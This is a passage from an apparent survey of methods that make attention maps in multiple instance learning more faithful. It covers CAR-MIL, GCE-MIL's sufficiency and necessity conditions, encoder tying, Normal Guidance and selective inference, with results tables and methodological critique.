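| Additive | 0.937 | 0.946 | 0.733 | 0.383 | 0.982 | 0.934 |
| CIA-MIL | 0.945 | 0.965 | 0.775 | 0.376 | 0.992 | 0.929 |
| CAR-MIL, absolute | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.764 | 0.408 | 0.999 | 0.948 |
| CAR-MIL, cosine | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.781 | 0.431 | 0.993 | 0.917 |

CIA-MIL loses about one point on each of the two subtyping tasks and gains 3.5 on TP53, where the standard deviations are between 2.5 and 4.3 points. CAR-MIL loses little or no performance, and both versions do better than ABMIL on TP53 and breast lesions. But neither kind of training clearly improves how well attention weights locate tumour. CIA-MIL's AUPRC is about the same as ABMIL's, while one CAR-MIL version's is slightly better and the other's slightly worse.

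The deletion results for CIA-MIL are not independent of its training, which rewards a network whose answer depends on its attention weights. Deleting the most attended patches is one way to disturb those weights. The larger drop in confidence does show that the new network relies more on those patches, but it is weaker evidence that the attention map would pass a different kind of test.

The same objection applies to the deletion test in CAR-MIL, where the model's confidence fell smoothly as patches were removed, while ABMIL's curve was irregular. The comparison was also uneven because Chraki and colleagues ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the discrepancy between its two branches. Together, those branches contain information about opposing evidence that ABMIL's single set of weights lacks.

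Bags of digits with known evidence give a fairer test, because training used only the bag labels. In the task with 8s and 9s, CAR-MIL and ABMIL both found the supporting digits with an AUPRC of 0.868. Averaged over supporting and opposing digits, CAR-MIL scored 0.897 and ABMIL 0.531. All of the gain therefore came from opposing digits, for which CAR-MIL has a counterfactual map and ABMIL has only its attention weights in reverse order.

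Chraki and colleagues also applied Single, which runs the network on one patch at a time, to the unmodified ABMIL. Without any retraining, it scored 0.877, nearly as well as CAR-MIL. On consecutive numbers, CAR-MIL led more clearly, scoring 0.846 against 0.785 for Single and 0.615 for ABMIL's attention.

Adding the counterfactual branch to TransMIL improved its attention map only slightly. On lymph nodes, ordinary TransMIL classified slides almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, but its attention had an AUPRC of only 0.282 for tumour patches, which the extra branch raised to 0.326. The gain was probably small because self-attention had already mixed the patches' features, and a penalty on the attention scores does not undo that.

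### Evidence that has to suffice on its own

A reader with limited time would prefer a handful of patches to a map of ten thousand. GCE-MIL, by Li and Su, wraps an existing network and trains it to select such a handful. Let $f(X)$ be the network's output for the whole bag, $S$ the selected patches and $X_S$ the bag that contains only those. Li and Su set three conditions:

$$|f(X_S)-f(X)|\le\delta_s, \qquad |f(X_{\neg S})-f(X)|\ge\delta_n, \qquad |f(X_\pi)-f(X_{S(\pi)})|\le\delta_r.$$

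The evidence is *sufficient* if the selected patches alone give nearly the same output. It is *necessary* if the output changes substantially when only the other patches, $X_{\neg S}$, remain. A deletion-based idea of faithfulness requires both. During training each patch has a gate $\pi_k$ between 0 and 1, but a user needs a definite list, $S(\pi)$, of the patches whose gates exceed a threshold. The selection is *recoverable* if replacing the gates with this list hardly changes the output.

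Sufficiency and necessity can conflict. Li and Su searched breast slides for groups of eight patches that preserved an ABMIL network's predicted class and lowered that class's probability by no more than 0.05. They found an average of 2.2 separate groups per slide, and 73% of slides had at least two. If two separate groups are each sufficient, neither is necessary, and only a selection that covers both can be both sufficient and necessary.

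Attention did reasonably well in that study. Keeping only the eight most attended patches lowered the probability by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.176 for eight random patches and 0.018 for groups found by search.

GCE-MIL ties its selection to eight short descriptions of tissue, such as "gland formation" and "mitotic activity", chosen for each task before training. A pathology model that processes both images and text turns the descriptions into vectors. The wrapper gives patch $k$ a match $r_{km}$ between 0 and 1 with description $m$, and the selection covers that description to the degree

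$$1-\prod_k (1-\pi_k r_{km}).$$

One fully selected patch with a match of 0.6 gives a coverage of 0.6, two such patches give 0.84 and three give 0.94. Each additional similar patch therefore adds less, which favours a varied selection. The training loss has three terms: the network's usual loss, a penalty if the average gate exceeds 0.05, and a term that aligns the gates with the descriptions. After training, software applies the threshold and repairs the list by adding patches that improve coverage.

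Li and Su tested GCE-MIL on nine networks and nine datasets. With ordinary attention, keeping only the top patches lowered *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the separate classes, by 0.078, while removing them lowered it by only 0.033. Macro-F1 was 0.722 when the networks used only GCE-MIL's selected patches and 0.640 when they used only the most attended ones. Removing GCE-MIL's selection hurt performance two to four times as much as removing the top patches did under ordinary attention, and the gap between the gates and the list shrank by a factor of four to seven. On average, macro-F1 for whole slides rose by 0.024 and the C-index for survival by 0.014.

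The sufficiency result is close to the training goal, since the network learns to predict through gates that are mostly near zero and the repair step checks whether the listed patches preserve the prediction. Necessity is a more independent test, because no term in the loss measures the effect of removing those patches. Aligning the gates with the descriptions increased the damage caused by removal from 0.318 to 0.403. However, a network that has learned to rely on a selected 5% of patches may predict poorly from the other 95% simply because such a bag differs from those used in training.

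All three conditions are relative to the model. In the invented example with green ink, the three ink patches are necessary and could well be sufficient, so they would count as good evidence. The tissue descriptions push the selection away from ink, but this helps only because the gates also change what the network uses. Adding the same descriptions to a finished network would make its map more plausible without changing what it uses.

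A sufficiency score also depends on which prediction the selected patches' prediction is compared with. Some systems first narrow a slide's patches to a pool of candidates and then pick the final patches from that pool. Suppose the predicted probability of tumour is 0.90 for the slide, 0.60 for the pool and 0.58 for the final patches. The prediction from the final patches is only 0.02 below the pool's but 0.32 below the slide's.

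Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *CHARTER*, measured how much the choice of reference prediction matters. They chose pools of 1,024 candidate patches either by the length of the patch vectors or at random, then drew 32 final patches at random from each pool. In 4 of 15 comparisons, the better strategy became the worse one when the reference changed from the prediction for the whole slide to the prediction for the pool. For TP53, choosing by vector length shifted the prediction by 0.16 to 0.23 before they drew the final patches. They recommend using the whole slide as the reference when the aim is to explain the slide's prediction. Li and Su's definition of sufficiency uses this reference.

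### Changing the encoder or the shape of the weights

The weak link in the text classifiers of 2019 was the recurrent encoder, which spread each word's information over many vectors. Tutek and Šnajder worked on that link directly. Their *tying* method adds a penalty on the average squared distance between each word's original embedding $e_t$ and its contextual embedding $h_t$,

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2,$$

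where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength. Another of their methods hides 15% of the words and trains the encoder to guess them from the rest. The table shows F1 with and without tying, and how many points the networks lose when the attention weights are in random order.

| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Loss from shuffling, ordinary | Loss from shuffling, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
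| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Performance fell by about one point on four datasets and not at all on the fifth, while the predictions depended much more on how the weights were distributed across words. On AG News, the average probability the network assigned to the correct class from a single word's vector fell from 0.89 to 0.62, so most words' vectors were no longer enough on their own to identify the class of the whole text.

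The penalty doesn't use the attention weights or the prediction, so the shuffling test is independent of it, unlike the deletion tests for CIA-MIL. The shuffling test can't show whether the largest weights fall on the right words. Tutek and Šnajder note that most of the datasets have no human annotations to check this, and they call their remedy "by no means foolproof".

Normal Guidance, the method that pushes attention on CT scans towards a bell curve, acts on the weights alone. For each scan, Harvey and colleagues add

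$$\lambda \sum_j r_j \log\frac{r_j}{a_j}$$

to the classification loss, where $a_j$ is the attention weight of slice $j$ and $r_j$ is the height of the bell curve there, scaled so that the heights sum to one. Training treats the curve as fixed during each update and then recalculates it from the new weights. This penalty is largest where the curve is high but the weight is small, so it mostly fills gaps near the centre. A single curve suits a single injury. For networks with several parallel attention calculations, each calculation has its own curve, so the weights can cover separate regions.

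Harvey and colleagues did not use the experts' slice labels for training or for choosing settings, so the large improvement on chest scans is independent evidence that the map finds the right slices. But the penalty assumes that disease occupies neighbouring slices and does not depend on how the head uses the slices, so it gives no particular reason to expect a more faithful map.

### Testing whether a highlighted patch is abnormal

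Another option is to leave the network unchanged and statistically test the patches it highlights. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, test whether a patch with a high attention score differs from normal tissue by more than chance would explain. An ordinary test gives wrong answers because it uses the same data that the network used to select the patch.

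Suppose a healthy slide has 1,000 patches, each with an abnormality score drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the network highlights every patch that scores above 2. It will highlight about 23 patches. A random healthy patch would score as high as any one of these less than 2.3% of the time, so an ordinary one-sided test at the usual 5% level would count all of them as significant, even though they are healthy.

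*Selective inference* corrects this by comparing each patch only with cases that would also have led to its selection. About 1.4% of all healthy patches score above 2.2, but among healthy patches that score above 2, the share is 61%, so a highlighted patch with a score of 2.2 has a corrected p-value of 0.61. For a score of 3.2, the correction raises the p-value from 0.0007 to 0.03, which is still significant. After the correction, only about one of the 23 healthy patches should be a false alarm.

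The real procedure makes two choices from the data. First, it selects patches whose attention score exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand. Second, for each selected patch, it finds the most similar patches in a separate collection of normal tissue and takes the most central of these as the reference. Hashimoto and colleagues chose a local reference because normal tissue varies a lot, and a patch of healthy muscle might look abnormal next to healthy fat. The test statistic is based on the distance between the selected patch and its reference. The corrected p-value has to account for both choices, so it is calculated only over data for which the procedure would have selected the same patch and the same reference.

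Hashimoto and colleagues report that the corrected test kept false alarms at the intended rate on artificial data and handwritten digits. It also detected more real differences than a simpler correction that imposes more conditions than necessary. The method does not reduce accuracy, and since the network never trains on the test, it cannot have learned to pass it.

A significant result supports a claim about the tissue, that the patch differs from similar normal patches. Hashimoto and colleagues list staining artefacts among their reasons to doubt attention maps, but a patch with such artefacts or ink on it may well also differ significantly from clean normal tissue.

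The result also does not measure how much the patch affected the prediction. In the network they describe, a sigmoid maps every attention score to between 0 and 1 before the softmax, so the largest weight is less than 2.72 times the smallest. In a bag of 10,000 patches, no patch can have a weight above 0.0003. A highlighted patch may therefore be highly significant but contribute very little to the pooled vector.
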